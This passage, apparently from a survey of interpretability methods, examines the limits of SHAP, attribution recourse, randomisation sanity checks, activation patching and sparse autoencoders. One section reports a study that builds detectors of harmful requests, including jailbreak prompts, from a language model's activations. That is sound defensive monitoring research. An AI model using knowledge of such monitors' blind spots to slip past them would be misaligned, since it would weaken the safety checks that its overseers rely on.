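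A user with a specific question can answer it by running the model directly. Suppose she wants to know whether the output changes when x rises by up to 0.05, and she knows that the output never changes faster than x does. If the output changes by 0.01 at some point in that range, it must differ from its starting value across at least a fifth of the range. Each run at a random point in the range therefore has at least a 20% chance of revealing a change, and 20 runs have about a 99% chance. If the output does not depend on x, the runs will never show a change. Knowing the limit on the slope would not make SHAP or integrated gradients reliable for this question, because the counterexamples can obey such a limit too.

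The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time. That is a lot, but their own SHAP calculations on tabular data combined 100 background samples with 500 subsets, or up to 50,000 runs per explanation. SHAP scores every feature with those runs, while running the model directly answers only the user's question. If the features change only very slightly, the gradient is enough.

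### Guidance that never jumps

Some people read an attribution as advice to raise the features with positive scores and lower those with negative scores. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) sets two requirements for such advice. The first is recourse sensitivity, which means that whenever a change within the user's reach would improve the outcome enough, the scores must point towards such a change. The second is robustness, which means the scores must vary continuously with the input.

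They proved that no attribution method can always meet both requirements. The theorem holds for almost any definition of a good enough outcome that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. For each such definition, there is a continuous model on which every method fails one requirement or the other. The theorem covers more methods, including LIME and counterfactual explanations, than the one about complete and linear scores.

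The model f = x² shows why. Suppose the user can move x by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. Increasing x by 2 changes the output by 4x + 4, which is enough if x is at least −0.75. Decreasing x by 2 changes it by 4 − 4x, which is enough if x is at most 0.75.

| Current x | Moves that work | Score must be |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.75 | left | negative |
| −0.75 to 0.75 | left or right | anything except zero |
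| above 0.75 | right | positive |

A continuous score that starts negative and ends positive must equal zero somewhere in the middle range. At that point it gives no direction, although either direction would work. For f(x) = x², the gradient and SmoothGrad both give 2x, so they fail at x = 0.

Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure with a program that checks profile pictures. The program accepts a picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. When the two are about equally bright, the user could lighten or darken the background to get the picture accepted. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps, and following them would not have changed the contrast.

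The theorem does not apply to models whose acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. For these models, the shortest change that reaches the region meets both requirements. Linear classifiers have this property, but adding one squared feature can remove it. The theorem also does not show that many people would receive erratic advice. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside, the shortest way out is unique except at the exact centre. But two people close together on opposite sides of the centre would get opposite advice.

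One way to avoid this problem is to report a set of directions instead of a single one. In the example, the explanation would be "left or right" for every x from −0.75 to 0.75. As x passes 0.75, "left" disappears, but "right" works on both sides of that point, so a tiny change in x never reverses the advice. Fokkema and colleagues offer this as a preliminary idea. With many features, the set could contain infinitely many directions, and someone would have to decide which to show.

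### When an irrelevant feature gets the highest score

Boolean models, whose features and output are all 0 or 1, can be small enough to check completely by hand. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use them in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* to compare Shapley values with logical reasons for a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if leaving out any feature would lose that guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

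One of their models outputs 1 when x₄ is 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it outputs 0, because all three are 1. Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ guarantees this output. If any of the three is free, changing it to 0 could change the output to 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁, x₂, x₃}, and x₄ is irrelevant.

To calculate the Shapley values, treat all 16 possible inputs as equally likely. What x₄ adds depends only on how many of the other three features arrive before it, and each number from 0 to 3 is equally likely:

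| Features present before x₄ | Average output without x₄ | Average output with x₄ | Credit to x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The irrelevant feature's average credit is 11/64, or about 0.17. All four scores must sum to 0 − 3/16, so the other three features get about −0.12 each. The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest score in absolute value. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such models exist for any number of features from four up.

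*Explainability is Not a Game* reports how common these problems are among all Boolean functions of four features. An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score in more than 99% of the functions, outranks a relevant one in more than 55%, and ranks first in 1.9%. A function counts if the problem arises for even one of its inputs, so the share of predictions affected is smaller. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, so the percentages may be very different for models trained on real data.

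Whether the score of 0.17 is wrong depends on what the reader wants to know. The average output doubles from 3/16 to 3/8 when x₄ is known to be 1, so the score correctly describes how x₄ shifts the output relative to a typical input. It would mislead someone who wants to know which features guarantee the prediction. The strict definition of relevance can also mislead, because x₄ would decide the output if x₁ changed to 0.

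A score of zero can be just as misleading. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a tree with two on-off features that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), changing x₂ alone has no effect, so only x₁ matters for keeping the output at 1. Yet the SHAP score is 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. Fixing x₁ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and fixing it after x₂ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel. An oncology study cited by Bilodeau and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's results. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers continuous features rather than on-off criteria like these, but the tree shows that the same inference can fail for on-off features.

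Létoffé and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the choice of v(S), not from Shapley's formula. They set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. They proved that a feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the four-feature model, v(S) becomes 1 when the last of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is added. Each of them is last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3 and x₄ scores 0. In the tree, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

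The repair has drawbacks. The new scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counts against the prediction. A set of features that guarantees the prediction for 99.9% of inputs gets the same value as an empty set. The guarantee must also hold for combinations of feature values that never occur, such as pregnant men.

A milder version sets v(S) to the share of inputs that keep the same prediction. On six small decision trees, the standard SHAP program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified program did so for none. For a Boolean model, however, this share is either the average output or one minus it, so x₄ still ranks highest in the four-feature example.

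### How hard is it to compute exact Shapley values?

The number of subsets in the Shapley calculation doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30 features. Some models allow a shortcut. For a linear model, for example, a simple product gives the marginal Shapley values.

A shortcut that works for all models is unlikely to exist. Because the scores are complete, the output at the input minus the sum of the scores equals the average output. In a Boolean model with n features and equally likely inputs, multiplying that average by 2ⁿ gives the number of inputs for which the output is 1. In the four-feature example, the average is 0 − (−3/16) = 3/16, and 3/16 × 16 = 3, which matches the three inputs that give an output of 1. A fast way to compute Shapley values for any Boolean formula would therefore also be a fast way to count the inputs that satisfy it. Problems at least as hard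 as this counting problem are called #P-hard, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast algorithm exists for them.

Some types of model have enough structure to avoid the problem. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) gives these results for marginal values, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size:

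| Model | Fast exact algorithm? |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | yes |
| Single decision tree | yes |
| Many trees that together predict a number | yes |
| Many trees that together predict a class | none expected |
| Common neural networks | none expected |

The negative results hold even when the features are independent. A tree ensemble that predicts a number adds up the outputs of its trees, so a program can explain each tree separately and add the scores. This doesn't work for a classifier, because it turns the combined output into a single class, and the scores for the separate trees no longer add up to the score for the whole model.

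*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for tensor networks, which represent a function of many features as a product of small arrays of numbers. Computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard for tensor networks in general, but it becomes tractable when the arrays for both the model and the data form a chain. Any decision tree can be rewritten in that form.

The repaired scores are harder to compute than the ordinary ones. Ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly for certain logic circuits whose structure makes counting easy, but Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing the repaired scores for these circuits is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm is very unlikely. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) had anticipated this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is a hard problem for these circuits, and computing a score that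 is zero only for irrelevant features would also decide relevance.

All these hardness results concern exact values and the most difficult models of each type. For a neural network with only a few features, a program can still check every subset. For larger models, a program can estimate a feature's score by drawing a random feature order and a random background row, recording how much the output changes when the feature is added, and averaging many such changes. If the output is always between 0 and 1, 10,000 draws give a standard error of at most 0.01, regardless of the number of features. That is precise enough for a feature with a score of 0.3, but not for reliably ranking hundreds of features with scores below 0.01.

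Approximation can change the order in which features are ranked. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP program's rankings with the exact ones on 3,200 cases from six datasets with Boolean features. The two rankings agreed on every pair of features in only 3.5% of cases, though some of the disagreements may be between features with nearly equal scores.

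## Can a method produce a convincing explanation of an untrained model?

Researchers can check an explanation method without knowing the right explanation by running it on an untrained neural network. They take a trained network, replace its parameters with random numbers so that it does no better than guessing, and explain the same input again. If the two explanations look much the same, the first one is not evidence of anything the network learned, however sensible it looks.

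An edge detector shows how an image can look like a convincing explanation without reflecting anything a model has learned. This standard image-processing program marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. Given a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird, and a viewer could easily mistake the outline for evidence that a classifier had used the bird's shape.

### Randomising an image classifier

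Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that produce importance maps of images. They randomised the layer nearest the output, recomputed the maps, and continued layer by layer towards the input until the whole network was random. For Inception v3, a photograph classifier, this took 17 steps. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

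The plain gradient and GradCAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer, both passed because their maps changed substantially when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's maps by GradCAM's. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random.

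With integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the bird remained visible after several steps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs became random, so the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The similarity comes from multiplying by the input. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, a trained network with slopes 2, −1, 3, 1, 2 gives the products 0, 0, 3, 1, 0. A random network with slopes −1, 3, −2, 1, −2 gives 0, 0, −2, 1, 0. Both maps show the two bright pixels on a blank background, and a display that drops the signs hides most of the difference.

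An explanation map can trace the edges in an image even when the network's filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The map shows the slope for each pixel, which is how much the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. This slope depends on which of the nine filter positions covering the pixel give a positive result. In a uniform area either all nine do or none do, so every pixel there has the same slope. At an edge only some do, so the slope is different.

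Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images. Yet Guided Backprop gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and the integrated gradients maps still showed the digit's shape clearly. An analyst who saw only these maps could mistake them for explanations of a working classifier.

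### Disputes over the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) replied that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a single digit on a blank background, the digit is the right thing to highlight. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit, so its map can match the trained network's even if the method isn't at fault.

They therefore designed tasks in which trained and random networks should respond to different parts of the image. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another, two photographs appeared together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In the examples shown, Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for trained networks differed from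 those for a random network. Its maps therefore depend on the model in some settings, but for an ordinary photograph of one centred object, the map looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to how researchers measure the change in an explanation after a model's weights are randomized. The usual similarity measures are close to zero for two unrelated noisy maps, and a low similarity counts as a good result. A method that ignored the network and produced new random noise each time would therefore score almost perfectly. This scoring also favors gradients of deep networks over smoother methods, because those gradients are noisy.

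They also object that randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the network working. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain water, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two groups contain the same number of internal values, but the values in one group are ten times as large. When random weights combine them, the weaker group makes the larger total contribution only about 6% of the time. A faithful explanation should therefore change only partly.

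Binder and colleagues also blurred the image regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. By this measure, Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. This test is imperfect too, because blurring creates unusual images. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can show whether an explanation depends on the parameters at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that the result of the randomisation test depends on how one randomises the network and measures similarity.

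Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. One version randomises from the input upwards and averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, which removes some of the noise. The gradient methods then did worse, and the largest gap between methods shrank, though only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version drops the comparison of maps. It measures the complexity of each map, ξ, by how evenly its scores spread over a set of bins, and computes

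(ξ after full randomisation − ξ before) ÷ ξ before

A method that always outputs noise gets a score of about zero on this measure, because its maps are equally complex for the trained and the random network. But the measure assumes that a random network should have a more complex explanation than a trained one. No method did best across all the networks and datasets tested.

Researchers still use the original test. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), the rank correlation for a new method fell from 1 to 0 when random values replaced the stored examples that a bird classifier compares images with, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 1.5%. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), by contrast, maps from a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 before and after randomisation, but that test changed only the last three feed-forward layers. By Binder and colleagues' argument,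 some of the similarity may come from the intact layers below. Randomising the whole network would help to show whether it does.

### Sentiment in a random language model

The problem also affects language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on a version of BERT, an early language model, with entirely random parameters. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activity over the words of each sentence. They then looked for signs of whether the review was positive or negative.

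Researchers first tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with sentiment, and some passed the usual 5% threshold. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove these. If there were 650 tests, about 32 would pass by chance. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 passes a single test, but dividing the threshold by 650 raises the required correlation to about 0.23, which chance alone would rarely produce.

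A probe trained on the same activity also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. The correction does not solve this problem, because the probe's accuracy may not be due to chance. The word vectors already carry some of the information, as in the earlier example of parts of speech. Even in a random network, a review containing "awful" tends to have a different average from one containing "wonderful". Only a comparison with random networks shows how much of a trained network's score comes from the words alone.

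### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into simpler pieces. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds the activity at each word as a sum of a few of them. The strength of each direction, which is zero most of the time, is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept. Since there can be tens of thousands of latents, a language model usually describes each one by reading passages where it is active and summarizing what they share. Researchers then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent is active.

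In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on randomised copies of them. Some copies had the parameter values from before training. Others had random values with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained word vectors. In a further control, the model received a new random vector each time a word appeared.

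For the largest model, the description scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while scores in the control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, which agrees with an earlier study that distinguished the two using a one-layer model.

The control suggests where the scores come from. In a random network, a latent may be active only on the word "Paris". The description "the word Paris" is then correct and predicts the latent well, so it scores highly. The random layers do not have to destroy this pattern. If the activity is x = Dz, where z lists a few active words and D holds their vectors, a layer that multiplies by a random matrix W gives

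Wx = (WD)z

The same short list z now describes the output, with new vectors WD. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which preserved or increased the sparsity in small simulations. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in the smallest Pythia model. Statistical patterns in the text appeared in the model's internal vectors before training, and training did not make those vectors more predictable.

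Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there were more abstract, while in random models it stayed low. The description scores did not show this difference because a latent for a single word can score as well as one for an abstract idea. Heap and colleagues do not rule out that autoencoders find more in trained models. They tested only one family of language models and note that an earlier study of transformers playing chess found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

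*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models but restricted what the autoencoders could learn. In one version, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training, and did about as well at editing facts in the model. However, each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which left room for a good deal of learning. With the directions fixed, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to 0.6 and the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Learning therefore affects the scores, but a high score alone is weak evidence that the directions are the right ones. On artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of them while explaining 71% of the variance.

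Other measures may separate trained from random systems better. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores on a random GPT-2, but the latents did not recur when the autoencoder was trained with another seed. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared several scores on trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activity. Two scores fell clearly without training, two hardly changed, and one was higher for the untrained autoencoder. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the raw dimensions of language models for 175 concepts without using an autoencoder. No concepts met its threshold in random copies of two models, but 11 did in a random copy of a third. It tested only one random copy of each model, so the counts might be somewhat different with another copy.

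### How to run a null test

One random network can reveal a problem, but measuring how unusual a trained network's result is takes many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a procedure that works with any method whose success has a numerical score:

1. Choose the null, meaning the kind of random system to compare with.
2. Draw B such systems and run the whole method on each, including any step that picks the best layer or result.
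3. Count how many of them score at least as well as the trained network.
4. Calculate p = (1 + that count) ÷ (B + 1).

The added 1s count the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 random networks, this minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the 20 matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 random networks, the minimum is 0.0099.

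Twenty draws are enough for one comparison but not for many. An analyst who tests 12 layers separately and divides the threshold by 12 needs a p-value below 0.0042, which requires at least 239 draws. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs only one test.

What a result means depends on the null model used for comparison. Comparing a trained model with a completely random network tests whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the layers above them tests whether the trained layers add anything. In one experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activity on their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after random layers but stayed slightly higher after trained ones, and by the final layers the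 difference was far too large to be chance. Comparing the probe with guessing would have made it look as if the layers supplied information that was already in the word vectors.

The same procedure tested sentiment using 1,000 sentences and 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. BERT may still compute sentiment in a way that averaging over all the words hides. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

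A method can pass a randomisation check without explaining the network. A program that turned the network's parameters into a scrambled list of numbers would pass, because randomising the parameters would completely change the list, but the list would explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. SHAP scores generally change when the network's output does, yet they may not show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower that output. When a probe does better on the trained network than on every random network, training has made some information easier to read from the network's activity, but the network may not use that information to produce its output.

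## Does examining a network's internal parts reveal its true mechanism?

To learn whether a network uses the information a probe finds in it, researchers have to interfere with the network while it runs. They can switch off a part or overwrite its activity with activity from another input, and see what happens to the output. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's computation from its internal parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) say in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a full explanation needs an algorithm and a map showing which parts of the network carry out each step of the algorithm.

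### Information the network does not use

Suppose a loan model holds two internal numbers, the applicant's income and her age, and its output is 3 × income + 0 × age. A probe can read the age perfectly from these numbers, but age has no effect on the output.

An analyst can check whether the model uses age by erasing that information and running the model again. Setting the second number to zero leaves every output unchanged, which correctly shows that the model ignores age. The check is less reliable if older applicants tend to earn more, because a probe can then partly predict age from income. To erase every trace of age, the analyst has to erase part of the income signal too. That changes the output, so the model seems to use age when it doesn't.

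A failed probe is also weak evidence that the network lacks the information. If two internal numbers are each 0 or 1, a linear probe cannot detect whether they differ, although the network's next layers could easily compute this.

### Removing parts and copying them between runs

Ablation tests use directly, but it can miss parts that have a backup. Take a network whose output is max(A, B), on an input where A = B = 1:

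| Parts set to 0 | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

When either of two parts in a network can fill in for the other, an analyst who ablates one part at a time measures no effect for either and may discard both, although together they produce the whole output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and cites work on the "hydra effect", in which other pathways in a language model compensate for the one that researchers removed. Testing every pair of parts would catch this case, but a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and catching the same problem among three parts would mean testing about 166 million triples.

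Activation patching copies a part's activity from one run into another. In a network that computes max(A, B), copying either A = 1 or B = 1 into a run where both are 0 raises the output to 1, but ablating either part alone when both are 1 has no effect. In a network that computes min(A, B), copying in either part alone has no effect, but ablating either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Ablation finds parts that the output needs, while this kind of patching finds parts that are enough to produce it, so an analyst who runs only one of the tests can miss a part that matters.

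Both tests also depend on the replacement value, much as SHAP depends on the value that replaces a missing feature. Suppose a part C equals 5 on every input, and the output is A + C − 5. Setting C to zero lowers the output by 5, which makes C look important, but setting it to its average of 5 changes nothing. C carries no information about the input, but the rest of the network relies on its constant value.

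### Patching through a dormant pathway

A network may spread one quantity over many neurons, so researchers often patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can produce the expected output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

A network with three internal parts is enough to show this. On input x, it sets P = x, Q = 0 and R = x, and its output is 2Q + R. P has no effect on the output, Q is always zero, and R does all the work. Now take two runs:

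| Run | P | Q | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch copies the average of P and Q from the x = 5 run and keeps the difference between them unchanged. That average is 0.5 in the original run and 2.5 in the x = 5 run, so P and Q both rise by 2. The output becomes 5, as it would if the input were 5. The patch works by pushing Q to a value that it never takes in an ordinary run, and copying P alone or Q alone would have changed nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that the network stores x in the average of P and Q, although an analyst would naturally draw that conclusion.

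Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in language models, on tasks that involve identifying who receives something in a sentence and recalling facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al.*, objected that explanations most researchers find intuitive and desirable would also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the patches. The arithmetic of the small example isn't in doubt, so the disagreement is about what should count as an illusion and how often patches in real models produce one. A researcher can reduce the risk by checking whether the patched activity stays within the range that the network produces without patching.

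### How many explanations fit one small network?

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that produces the behaviour to be explained. Researchers can look for a circuit that matches the full network's outputs and then interpret its parts. Or they can start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for activity that plays the role of each of its variables. To test the candidate, they change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and score the match by the fraction of tests in which the two outputs agree.

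Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies on networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If each layer is fully connected to the next, such a network has 18 connections, and there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which to keep. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Searching for algorithms did not identify a single explanation either. The researchers tried only two algorithms, and the network matched both with a score of 1, each in more than one place.

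An even smaller network shows how this can happen. Let the inputs be a and b, and let the three hidden neurons be

h₁ = 2a + b

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₃ = b

The network computes 0.5h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5h₃ and answers 1 if the result is above 0.4.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
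| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The neuron h₁ can be interpreted in at least two ways. If we count any value above 0.5 as "on", h₁ computes "a or b", and the network answers 1 when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. If we count only values above 1.5 as "on", h₁ computes "a", and the network answers 1 when h₁ or h₃ is on and h₂ is off. Both accounts are right for all four inputs. The circuit isn't unique either, because without h₃ the results are 0, 0.5, 1 and −0.5, which still give the right answers.

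Interventions can distinguish the two accounts, but each account fails one test. When a = 1 and b = 0, lowering h₁ from 2 to 1 leaves the answer at 1, which only the "a or b" account predicts. When a = 0 and b = 1, lowering h₁ from 1 to 0 also leaves the answer at 1, which only the "a" account predicts. Both accounts fail because the network adds up quantities and neither account includes that addition. A stricter test may therefore rule out both explanations that an analyst had found acceptable.

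Testing alignment with an algorithm has a further weakness when researchers place no limit on how they match activity to variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can then be mapped to any algorithm. This is partly because, if a network's activity is different for every input, a powerful enough mapping can identify the input from the activity and look up the value that a variable in the algorithm would have for it. The match is perfect because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm's computation. The theorem goes beyond this example by covering interventions as well as reading off values.

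Most researchers therefore allow only linear mappings, which are too simple to act as look-up tables for most algorithms. This restriction makes sense if networks represent concepts as directions in their activity, but otherwise a linear search may miss the real algorithm. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in nonlinear mappings. A good alignment score is therefore evidence about the network only when combined with an assumption about how the network encodes information.

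### Do sparse autoencoders find the network's own concepts?

Circuits are hard to interpret if each part mixes several concepts. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would solve this, but nobody has a list of the network's true concepts to compare with the autoencoders' latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether the latents helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activity of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

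They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. For the main test they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some containing jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals. They expected a detector built from a few clear concepts to perform best on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

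Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the full activity did better on the unfamiliar prompts, ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. No single latent could fit even the training data. Around 20 latents together fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

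Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. If the reconstruction kept everything relevant, these probes should have matched the ones trained on the original.

| Autoencoder | Score lost, familiar prompts | Score lost, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The autoencoders had lost some information that mattered, and the loss hardly showed until the prompts changed.

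Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoders had missed a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe combines many weaker signals. The probe's success also doesn't show that Gemma uses the probe's direction, though a monitor that catches harmful requests would be useful either way.

The latents did help find a flaw in the data. One latent responded to question marks, and it was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless training set contained questions. The researchers fixed this before the main experiment, which probably helped the linear probes too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could reveal such accidental patterns about as well.

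Smith and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of averaging description scores over all latents. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 latents each respond to one pair of words and score 1, while the other 1,000 are unintelligible and score 0. The average score is 0.9. But if the unintelligible latents account for 95% of all activity, an average weighted by how often each latent is active is only 0.05.

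### Tracing one answer through a large model

An attribution graph is meant to show how a language model arrived at a particular answer. Researchers replace some of the model's layers with an approximation made of sparse latents, label the latents, and draw links showing how much each one contributes to later latents and to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that these graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Because the researchers were judging whether an explanation seemed plausible, and the graphs describe the approximation, they tested their explanations by intervening on the original model.

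The labels on the graph can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Similar text activated both, and both promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing. The second latent fed into later latents that deal with the numerical codes for colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

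The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, in which only one latent per group affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to affect the answer. A score of 0 means Claude always put the right latent first, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Score |
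|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it most, plus later latents it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

These figures are rough because there were only ten groups. Latents are usually labelled from the text that activates them, but with only that text, the model did hardly better than chance at picking out the latent that mattered. Adding the later connections helped, but the model still often ranked the wrong latent first.

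### Are single neurons readable after all?

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers labelled neurons by looking at the inputs that activated them most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a neuron can appear to stand for one simple concept in one collection of text and a different one in another, partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write. For example, if a neuron responded to lists of names, its top examples would be team line-ups in sports reports and cast lists in film reviews. An analyst who had only one of these collections would give the neuron too narrow a label.

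In this imaginary case, a single description covers both uses. Many researchers came to believe that real neurons often had no such description. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The theory of superposition holds that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

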